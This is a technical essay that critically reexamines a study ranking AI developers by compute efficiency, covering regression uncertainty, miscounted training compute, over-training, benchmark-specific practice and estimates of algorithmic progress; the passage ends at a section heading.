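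The ranges for these three are probably so wide because their models used far more compute than those of the small developers. Comparing the two groups means extending the regression line from one to the other, and its slope has a standard error of 0.19. Over 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute, that error becomes 0.67 in log-odds, close to the standard errors in the table.

An error in the slope also affects the conversion. Microsoft's effect would correspond to a factor of about 230 if the true slope were one standard error lower, at 0.60, and to a factor of 27 if it were one standard error higher.

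### Does the ranking survive in other samples?

Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the 122 models from the ten major developers, then separately on the half trained with more compute and the half trained with less. These samples exclude small developers, so the next table uses Meta as the reference. Each figure is the difference between two developer effects, divided by the sample's slope and converted to a multiple.

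| Developer | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The 61 with the most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Google | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 1.6 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1.8 | 52 |
| 01.AI | 4.8 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 17 | 9.5 |
| Nvidia | 13 | 20 | 1/22,000 |

Qwen is ahead of Meta in all three samples, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. DeepSeek moves from last place in the full sample to well above both Meta and Qwen among the larger models. Nvidia falls from first place to last, behind Meta by a factor of 22,000. No difference in training technique could be that large. The gap more likely comes from one or two large Nvidia models with very low scores, in a sample of only 61 models from ten developers.

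The slope also differs by model size. It is 1.10 among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones, so the same gap in log-odds converts to very different amounts of compute. A gap of 0.3 is a factor of 1.9 with the steeper slope and 4.4 with the flatter one. Mertens and colleagues found no significant difference in slope between release periods, but the difference between small and large models is still a strong reason to doubt that one slope fits every developer.

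(The paper also prints effects for the smaller half. Qwen's is +1.43 while those of the other developers are all negative, which looks like a missing minus sign, so the comparison between Qwen and Meta is not usable there.)

### One developer, many efficiencies

The regression leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to divide the explained variation among compute, periods and developers. A factor's contribution depends on which factors are already in the regression, so the method adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's gains.

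| Source of variation | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Release period | 3% | 5% |
| Individual model (residual) | 47% | 36% |

In both samples, differences between individual models account for more than twice as much of the variation as differences between developers. These shares depend on which models are sampled, though. Compute accounts for a large share partly because it varies so much. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. In a sample of models with similar compute, the developer's share would be larger even if each developer's efficiency were unchanged.

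The residuals, which remain after the regression accounts for developer and period, can also be converted to compute factors. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times more compute-efficient on MMLU-Pro than those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, the gap is 186-fold.

If the residuals follow a bell curve with the same width for every developer, two random models from one developer typically differ by a factor of four in compute efficiency. Qwen's advantage over Meta in the full sample is only a factor of 1.5, so a random Qwen model would be more efficient than a random Meta model about 57% of the time. For Microsoft against Meta, it would be about 89%.

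The spread also casts doubt on the narrow ranges for Microsoft and Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, which allows the errors of one developer's models to be correlated. But a regression with a separate effect for Nvidia makes the residuals of Nvidia's models average zero, so the clustered standard error reflects almost nothing of how widely those models scatter or how few there are. With scatter of the size just described, a standard error of 0.07 for Nvidia would require averaging about 50 models, and 0.09 for Microsoft would require about 33. All ten developers together have 122. For a developer with 12 models, the scatter alone would make the compute factor uncertain by about 2.3 times in either direction.

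Only part of the 41-fold spread is real variation in efficiency. The residual also includes errors in the scores and compute estimates, as well as differences in specialisation, because a model tuned for conversation or code may do worse on MMLU-Pro without being a worse use of compute. It also includes any change in a developer's efficiency over time, since each developer has only one effect for all two and a half years. Meta's effect, for example, averages over Llama 2 and Llama 3.

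### What counts as a model, and how much compute it used

Many of the 809 entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the leaderboard. They usually gave a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. The data therefore contain far fewer independent training runs than entries.

This also complicates the baseline. The ten major developers account for only 122 entries, so the researchers must have counted most fine-tunes under whoever did the tuning. If a small company tunes a Llama model, the result counts as the small company's model but with Meta's compute. Meta's factor of 4.8 then partly reflects how Meta's models compare with other people's modifications of them. Comparisons between two major developers avoid most of this problem because the baseline cancels out.

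The main regression does not estimate a separate effect for Mistral. Developers qualified for one if they had more than three models in the data and at least one with a corrected MMLU-Pro score above 30%. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic qualified instead by having well-known, high-performing models. The researchers report similar results for the other developers when they add Mistral, IBM or Tencent, but these results are not an estimate of Mistral's efficiency.

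For closed models, the compute figures are outsiders' guesses. The researchers took many of them from *Models Table*, a spreadsheet on LifeArchitect.ai. The spreadsheet lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 5.4 trillion parameters. OpenAI never published the model's size, and the outside estimates that Fortune (2025) reported went up to 4 or 5 trillion.

*Models Table* also counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones. It lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters. Mertens and colleagues use 10^25.8 FLOPs for this model, which is consistent with training all 685 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 activates only about 37 billion parameters per token, so its training compute was closer to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 18 times less. This overcount may partly explain DeepSeek's low factor in the full sample.

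Random errors in compute also flatten the fitted slope, so every developer effect translates into a larger multiple of compute.

### How much of the frontier is compute?

The study's best-known result is about the frontier, meaning the highest MMLU-Pro score in the data at a given time. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance there, and that no company or country is likely to keep its lead without access to more compute. Away from the frontier, they find that developers' own techniques and shared progress matter much more. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, includes both findings. Robotics and Automation News (2026) led with the frontier finding and reported that computing power, not secret technique, drives progress. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet.

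The researchers compared two pairs of models and split the change in log-odds within each pair among the terms of the regression. One pair is the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The other is two small models that both pass 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Component | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
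|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOPs. Multiplying this growth of 3.7 orders of magnitude by the slope gives the 2.9 in the table, which is more than the total improvement. The negative term for the individual model means that GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B is relative to other Meta models.

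The 80–90% figure comes from a different calculation, which divides up the level of each model's score instead of the change in score. Mertens and colleagues add up the regression terms for one model and calculate the share of the sum that comes from compute, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. But log-compute has no natural zero, so the share depends on where one starts counting, even with the same regression and models. The published shares follow if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

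| Compute counted from | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 96% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 34% | 78% |

The claim that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance has no fixed meaning because the percentage depends on the starting point. Measuring the change between two models is better because the starting point cancels out, but the result depends on which models are chosen and on their compute estimates.

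The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, compared with 4 × 10²⁷ in the study. Counting total parameters instead of active ones could explain part of the difference. For GPT-4, Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* puts the total at over 1 trillion and the active number at about 200 billion, with large error bars. With Epoch AI's range and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds, or roughly 70% to 90%, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient.

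Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis on 793 models without the *Models Table* estimates. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes +1.5. The published figures for this comparison don't add up: the four components sum to 1.2, the total is given as 2.5, and the two scores themselves imply 1.8. Taking 1.8 as correct, compute accounts for about 80% of the gain. But this figure still uses DeepSeek-V3's total parameters. With the active parameters, its compute is only about four times that of Llama 2 70B, and the contribution falls to 0.5, or a little over a quarter of the gain. (A full correction would refit the slope with active parameters for every model of this type.)

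The starting model matters as well. Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the data for its period, but GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, was much stronger and had used far more compute. Starting from an open model and ending with a closed one adds the gap between open and closed models to the growth over time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At a slope of 0.789, a threefold increase in compute adds less than 0.4 in log-odds.

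Some of those models reason before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten such models because their data don't include the compute used while answering. They report that including these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. GPT-5, a later model, seems to fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results on many useful tasks by putting more of the compute into post-training, the stage after the main training run. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

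The frontier can also be defined by measures other than the highest MMLU-Pro score, such as coding ability. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

More compute clearly helped developers reach higher scores, and the effect was large, with a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase. Compute could account for anywhere from a quarter to all of the improvement at the frontier, depending on which models one compares and how one counts their compute.

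### Do developers differ more on small models?

For small models, the researchers found that the least compute a major developer used to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOPs for Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Minitron 4B. In their decomposition, shared progress and the switch from Google to Nvidia contributed about equally to this reduction.

The comparison favours developer effects because the model that reached 15% with the least compute tends to come from a developer with a high estimated efficiency. The contribution of +0.8 is Nvidia's effect minus Google's. The comparison also depends on how one counts Minitron's compute. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and retraining it, and the figure of 10^21.4 FLOPs seems to leave out the larger model's training, since it corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens at 4 billion parameters.

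In a direct test, Mertens and colleagues regressed the ten developers' compute factors on the relative size of their models. Developers with models ten times larger had factors 6.6 points lower, but with so few developers the result was not statistically significant.

The split by compute supports the claim better. Five developers have usable effects in both halves: DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Microsoft and 01.AI. Microsoft is the most efficient in each half and Meta the least. The gap between them is 37-fold among the smaller models and 9.5-fold among the larger ones. Microsoft's models include the Phi family, so part of the 37-fold gap may come from not counting the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training text.

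## What do the gaps reveal about training recipes?

Microsoft and Nvidia have the two highest factors in Mertens and colleagues' ranking, about 60 each. Both companies built some of their small models with help from larger ones. A family or developer term includes everything that affects a benchmark score without changing 6ND, and only part of that is a better recipe in the usual sense.

| What the term absorbs | Effect on the term | Evidence that separates it from the rest |
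|---|---|---|
| Quality and mixture of training text | Up on benchmarks that resemble the text, sometimes down on others | Training runs that change only the data |
| Architecture | Up if the model learns more per operation | Training runs that change only the architecture |
| Too many or too few tokens per parameter | Down | A loss formula with separate terms for size and tokens |
| Compute outside the count, such as a teacher model's | Up | The teacher's size and token count |
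| Practice on the kind of task in the benchmark | Up | The same fine-tuning for every model before the test |

### Over-training

A developer over-trains a model by using more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute, usually to get a small model that is cheap to run. To find the best split between size and tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built with the result:

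L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss floor, and the other two terms are the avoidable losses from limited model size and limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

If compute stays fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the loss from the missing tokens, which happens when

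α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With the published constants, limited size then accounts for 45% of the avoidable loss and limited text for 55%.

Llama-3 8B is far from this balance. Its size term is 0.175 and its token term is 0.084, for a total of 0.259. A balanced model with the same total would have 26 billion parameters, train on 2.3 trillion tokens, and take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Meta used 7.2 × 10²³, or 2.0 times as much. Llama-2 7B used only 1.14 times the optimal amount. These figures and the corrected factors below were calculated from the constants and the data that Ruan and colleagues list, and are not published results.

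Correcting a compute factor means replacing each model's actual compute with the optimal compute for its predicted loss. The two Llama 2 models that define the reference line need the same correction. The last column uses different constants, explained below.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | MMLU factor, uncorrected | Corrected, published constants | Corrected, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
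| Llama-3 8B | 1,875 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 214 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 571 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

With the published constants, the correction moves Llama-3 8B from slightly less efficient than Llama 2 to clearly more efficient. It barely changes the factor for Llama-3 70B, which used only 1.03 times its optimal compute. That model's low factor probably has more to do with extrapolating the reference line towards MMLU's ceiling.

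Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind the Chinchilla formula and re-estimated its constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, returns from extra tokens diminish faster, so over-training wastes more compute. Llama-3 8B used 5.5 times the optimal compute, and Llama-2 7B used 1.9 times.

A good reason to prefer the re-estimated constants is that they agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' other estimates of the best split, which gave a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to set the standard length of its training runs. The balanced equivalent of Llama-3 8B has 19 tokens per parameter with the re-estimated constants, but 89 with the published ones.

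Even so, 4.2 is not a reliable figure for Llama-3 8B. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Llama 3 used. The correction also assumes that two models with the same predicted loss get the same MMLU score, whatever their sizes. It is more certain that over-training hides some of Llama 3's efficiency than how much it hides, because the choice of constants changes the corrected factor more than the correction changed the uncorrected factor with the original constants.

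Whether over-training wastes compute depends on how much people use the model. When it runs, Llama-3 8B needs 3.6 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token than the balanced 26-billion-parameter model. With the published constants, these savings exceed Meta's extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use.

Training on too few tokens also lowers the term, as with BLOOM-176B. The Llama 2 line, extended below the smallest Llama 2 model, reaches BLOOM's MMLU score with only about a fifteenth of BLOOM's compute. According to the Chinchilla formula, BigScience used 2.7 times the minimum compute needed for the same loss with the published constants, and 1.5 times with the re-estimated ones. Most of BLOOM's disadvantage on MMLU therefore has another cause, possibly its multilingual training text.

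### Compute outside the count

The estimate 6ND leaves out the compute of any other model that wrote the training text or acted as a teacher.

Microsoft's Phi-1.5 is the most striking example in Ruan and colleagues' data. It scores 43.9% on MMLU, matching Llama-2 7B with 1/72 of the training compute (1.17 × 10²¹ FLOPs). Its advantage is much smaller on other benchmarks. The same kind of calculation gives a factor of about 7 on HellaSwag, and on the multilingual XWinograd, Phi-1.5 scores 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

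The compute used to generate synthetic text is easy to estimate from the teacher model's size and the amount of text. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generated 20 billion tokens for Phi-1.5. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that would take 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than three times the compute counted for Phi-1.5. Including it would lower the factor from 72 to about 16. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

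Nvidia disclosed enough about its Minitron models for this calculation to use real figures. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) started from Nemotron-4 15B, a 15.6-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens. They ranked its components by how strongly each responded to 1,024 sample texts and removed the least important ones (pruning). They then retrained the remaining network to match the original model's next-token probabilities (distillation). Retraining took only 94 billion tokens for each small model. They pruned the 4-billion-parameter model from the 8-billion-parameter one, again distilling from Nemotron-4 15B.

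The table applies the Llama 2 line to the MMLU scores that Muralidharan and colleagues report. "Everything upstream" means the parent's training, the teacher's predictions during retraining and, for the smaller model, the intermediate 8-billion-parameter step. The factors, again simple arithmetic, may be up to a fifth too high because Llama-2 7B scores two points higher in Nvidia's own tests than on the leaderboard.

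| Model and what the count includes | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | MMLU | Factor relative to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 8B, trained from scratch | 194 | 54.7% | 1.1 |
| Nemotron-4 15B, the parent | 749 | 66.6% | 0.8 |
| Minitron 8B, retraining only | 4.7 | 63.8% | 100 |
| Minitron 8B, everything upstream | 756 | 63.8% | 0.6 |
| Minitron 4B, retraining only | 2.4 | 58.6% | 125 |
| Minitron 4B, everything upstream | 762 | 58.6% | 0.4 |

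Mertens and colleagues' compute figure for Minitron 4B matches the retraining-only row, so Nvidia's high developer effect comes at least partly from models whose compute figures leave out the training of their parent models. For Minitron 4B, even running the teacher to make predictions during retraining took more compute (2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs) than training the small model.

Adding the parent's full training compute to each small model's total counts it several times. If the three models share it equally, the factor is 1.8 for Minitron 8B and 1.2 for Minitron 4B. In a similar calculation for the whole family, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that pruning and distillation cut total compute by a factor of 1.8 compared with training all three models from scratch on the same number of tokens, even though each additional model needs 40 times fewer tokens.

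Pruning and distillation do help a developer that already has the parent model. In a test that Muralidharan and colleagues describe as using equal compute, a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A pruned model retrained without distillation also scored 24%. A pruned and distilled model reached 38% with 100 billion tokens, and 42% when it was pruned from the 8-billion-parameter model instead of directly from the 15-billion-parameter one. Training from scratch on 400 billion tokens, which takes more compute than either distilled run, gave only 26%.

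Developers continue to use this approach. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) compresses an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model to 4 billion parameters and uses an 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher during fine-tuning. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to a Polish language model. A compute regression that counts only the compressed models' own training tokens will produce a very high efficiency estimate for the developers that compressed them.

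### Practice for the test

A developer can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from training on the actual test questions. Their examples include adding instructions and answers to the main training data (as Alibaba did for Qwen), rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers, and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores (as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3). They consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

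They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those from before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. Their regression was

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

where r is the score from guessing and c is the log-compute at which models start to beat it. The variable "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones, so θ is the later models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Around a score of 50%, 7.3 points on MMLU are worth about 1.9 times the compute on the Llama 2 line.

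The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens). For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). The later models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is about 7% of the original gap on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K, and was no longer statistically significant.

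| Benchmark | Advantage of later models before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-C, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows come from an experiment with the question format. The usual versions of ARC-C and HellaSwag don't list the answer options in the prompt. Instead, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the later models led by only 0.1 points on ARC-C and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as in MMLU, the advantage grew to more than 11 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU shrank the later models' advantage there to 0.8 points.

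This makes contamination an unlikely explanation, since leaked questions should help in both formats. It also helps explain why Qwen1.5-7B has a factor of 2.4 on MMLU but only 0.58 on HellaSwag, where the leaderboard uses the format without options.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar trends and none looked superior. The older models gained most, which suggests that they had the knowledge but had never learned to deal with the format.

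As a further check, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with their original versions. This produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar in size to those between older and newer models. Both gaps fell to 0.6 points after all the models received the same fine-tuning, so this adjustment can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

Practice data arguably teach real skills. A model that solves more school mathematics problems is better at mathematics, and few users care when in training it learned to solve them. This argument is stronger for GSM8K, where the model has to work out the answer itself, than for MMLU, where the format experiment suggests that the later models were mostly better at choosing among labelled options. There is no comparable evidence that the gain on GSM8K is only a matter of format.

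Equal scores after fine-tuning are consistent with the later models having real skill, since the fine-tuning may have taught the older models the same skill. But the older models needed little extra training to catch up. Three passes through 200 million tokens of mathematics add 0.03% to Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens. A higher MMLU or GSM8K score is therefore poor evidence that a developer's main training run gets more learning from each unit of compute, because a competitor can get most of the same gain with so little training. Base models also usually go through further training before anyone uses them, so their scores after the same fine-tuning are probably the more useful comparison.

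The adjusted comparison still doesn't account for over-training. If Qwen1.5-7B and a Llama 2 model with nearly the same compute, such as Llama-2 13B, reach the same score after practice, Qwen1.5-7B does so with a less favourable split between size and tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, its recipe would then be about 1.3 times as efficient as Llama 2's with the published constants and 1.8 times with the re-estimated ones. Most of the original factor of 2.4 on MMLU seems to come from practice, but over-training hides a modest advantage in Qwen1.5-7B's recipe.

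### Experiments that change only the data

The comparisons so far all correct for recipe differences after the fact. Li and colleagues instead keep the architecture, training procedure and compute fixed and change only the training text. Their benchmark provides 240 trillion tokens of web text, from which participants select a training set, and five standard training runs that range from 2.0 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs. They ran 416 experiments themselves.

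The main measure, CORE, is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, corrected for guessing, with a maximum of 100. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens from C4, an older public dataset, scored 34.2. Training on RefinedWeb, which filters spam and repeated text more strictly, gave 36.9. The largest single gain came from adding a simple classifier that rates each document by its words and word pairs. Keeping only the top 10% of documents raised the score to 41.0.

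These gains can also be expressed in compute. The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, competes with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered public dataset:

| Training data for a 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

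DCLM-Baseline does slightly better than FineWeb-Edu with half the tokens, which gives it a compute factor of a little over 2. Doubling the tokens adds 3.2 to 4.8 points of CORE in the table, so the 6.8-point gap between C4 and the classifier's selection is equivalent to roughly three to four times the compute.

Li and colleagues also compare their models with Meta's, which differ in more than training data. Their model trained on 280 billion tokens roughly matches Llama-2 7B on CORE and beats it by five points on MMLU, with a seventh of the compute. A longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added to the data, comes close to Llama-3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. Meta's over-training accounts for part of these gaps. Applying the Chinchilla correction to both models in each comparison reduces the factor of 7 to between 4 and 6, and the factor of 6.6 to between 2.5 and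 4, depending on the constants. The comparison also favours Li and colleagues' models because it focuses on their strengths; they report that the models do less well on code and mathematics.

The effects of better data and of practice for the test are hard to separate, even in a controlled experiment. The best classifier was trained to recognise good text using instruction-style data and popular posts from a forum that explains things simply. With Wikipedia as the training data instead, CORE was 35.7 and MMLU fell from 29.2% to 27.0%. Selecting text that resembles questions and answers may well amount to training on the test task in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' sense. But CORE covers many kinds of task, including HellaSwag, so familiarity with multiple-choice questions can't account for all of the gain. Contamination probably doesn't either, since the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8%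 to 52.7%, when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained.

The results seem to carry over to larger models, at least within the range of the experiments. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters correlated at 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion and at 0.84 with scores at just 0.4 billion. Li and colleagues did not train anything above 7 billion parameters, and they could not explore how much results vary between repeated runs. They note that newer datasets, such as Nemotron-CC and the one for Olmo 2, have since built and improved on their work.

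### What about architecture?

These experiments show that matching Llama-3 8B with far less compute doesn't require a novel architecture. They all use one standard architecture, so they cannot measure what a different one would add.

Pruning experiments give some controlled evidence on a narrower question, how a model's shape affects its performance. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the same 15-billion-parameter model down in different ways and retrained each version on 1.8 billion tokens. Making the layers narrower gave a loss of 2.05 with 7.7 billion parameters. Removing whole layers gave a worse loss, 2.16, even though the model was larger, at 9.4 billion. Before retraining, however, a version that combined both methods had the lower loss. *Minitron-SSM* reports a similar experiment on a newer design that includes Mamba layers, which process text differently from the usual attention layers.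 Removing whole Mamba heads, the parallel units within those layers, consistently gave lower loss and faster models than removing channels inside each head. These results show that shape matters when a developer compresses a model, but they don't measure how much compute a better architecture saves in training from scratch.

### Are the ingredients large enough?

In controlled experiments, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 2 over a good public dataset and 3 to 4 over an older one. These gains are as large as many of the fitted gaps between major developers. Qwen's advantage over Meta in Mertens and colleagues' samples is a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, which better text selection or some practice for the test could easily produce without any secret technique. The advantage doesn't show whether Alibaba did better at selecting text or at preparing for the test.

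The same experiments make the 41-fold spread among models from the same developers less surprising. Changing only the details of the classifier moved MMLU scores from 35% to 44% at equal compute, a gain that would take roughly twice the compute on the Llama 2 line. A developer that changes its filter, token count and mixture of sources between releases could easily produce models whose compute efficiency differs several-fold, even before counting any errors in the compute estimates.

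No controlled data experiment described here produced a gap close to a factor of 60, whereas leaving out the parent model's training compute produced factors of 100 or more for Minitron. Uncounted compute is therefore the most likely reason for the largest gaps. For Phi, good text selection and exam-like material probably contribute too, but nobody can tell how much each cause contributes unless Microsoft discloses how much text its teacher models wrote.

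The separate gains overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied to explain a large gap. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised CORE by 2.2 points when the rest of the data came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from DCLM-Baseline. An ingredient that helped one family may not help another whose data are already good.

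## What do the gaps reveal about algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a score that took 10²⁴ FLOPs one year takes 2 × 10²³ FLOPs the next, progress was 5× that year. This measure includes gains from better training text as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

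A compute factor measures the same kind of saving between two families, so sorting the factors by the families' release dates gives a rough estimate of progress. The table does this with the MMLU factors relative to Llama 2 from the earlier sections.

| Model or family | Release | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 0.07 |
| Llama | February 2023 | about 1 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 1 |
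| Qwen1.5-7B | February 2024 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | April 2024 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 2.7 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these six factors implies growth of 3.3-fold a year, but only 1.6-fold without BLOOM. More than half of the trend therefore depends on one multilingual model that scored near chance on an English test. The trend also depends on the benchmark. Progress after Llama 2 would look negative on HellaSwag, where Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3 8B both have factors below 1.

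### Why compute, date and developer are hard to separate

Even a smooth trend across many families would be hard to interpret, because later models usually use more compute and often come from different developers. In the invented example below, each model uses ten times the compute of the one before.

| Invented model | Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10²² | −1.0 |
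| B | 2023 | 10²³ | 0.2 |
| C | 2024 | 10²⁴ | 1.4 |

Suppose one researcher estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds and each year adds 0.2, while another estimates that a tenfold increase and a year each add 0.6. Both estimates fit all three scores exactly. As with developer effects, dividing the yearly gain by the gain per tenfold increase in compute converts it to compute. The first estimate implies progress of 10^(0.2/1.0), or 1.6× a year, and the second implies 10^(0.6/0.6), or 10× a year.

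If three different developers trained the models, a third split fits the data with no progress over time. In that split, compute again adds 1.0 per tenfold increase, and the second and third developers are 0.2 and 0.4 better than the first.

More generally, if frontier capability rises by g a year and log-compute by c a year, then

log(yearly progress) = g / β − c

where β is the capability gained per tenfold increase in compute. Release records give g and c fairly directly, so the estimate depends mostly on β. A smaller β leaves more of the improvement for algorithms to explain, and it also makes each unit of that improvement worth more compute.

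A recent model trained with little compute would help distinguish the two splits. In the example, a 2024 model trained with only 10²² FLOPs should score 35% under the first split and 55% under the second. Real data contain many small recent models, but developers distilled some of them from larger ones, so their compute figures leave out some of the compute used to create them.

Families offer a cleaner way to find β, because their members differ mostly in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took its slope from the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each. It then attributed any improvement among frontier models that the slope didn't explain to algorithmic progress, excluding distilled models where they could be identified. Its central estimate is about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×.

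The table shows how much the result depends on the slope. Its last column applies the formula above to a capability gain of 0.55 a year, the researchers' own figure for the frontier, and assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites that growth rate as an estimate for notable models.

| Source of the slope | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Published progress per year (95% interval) | Progress from the formula |
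|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 5× (2–10×) | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20× (7–50×) | 24× |
| Average of the three | 0.39 | 6× (1–50×) | 6× |

The formula nearly reproduces the published results, so the choice of model family explains most of the difference between 4× and 20×. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to exclude it.

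### Estimates for the average model

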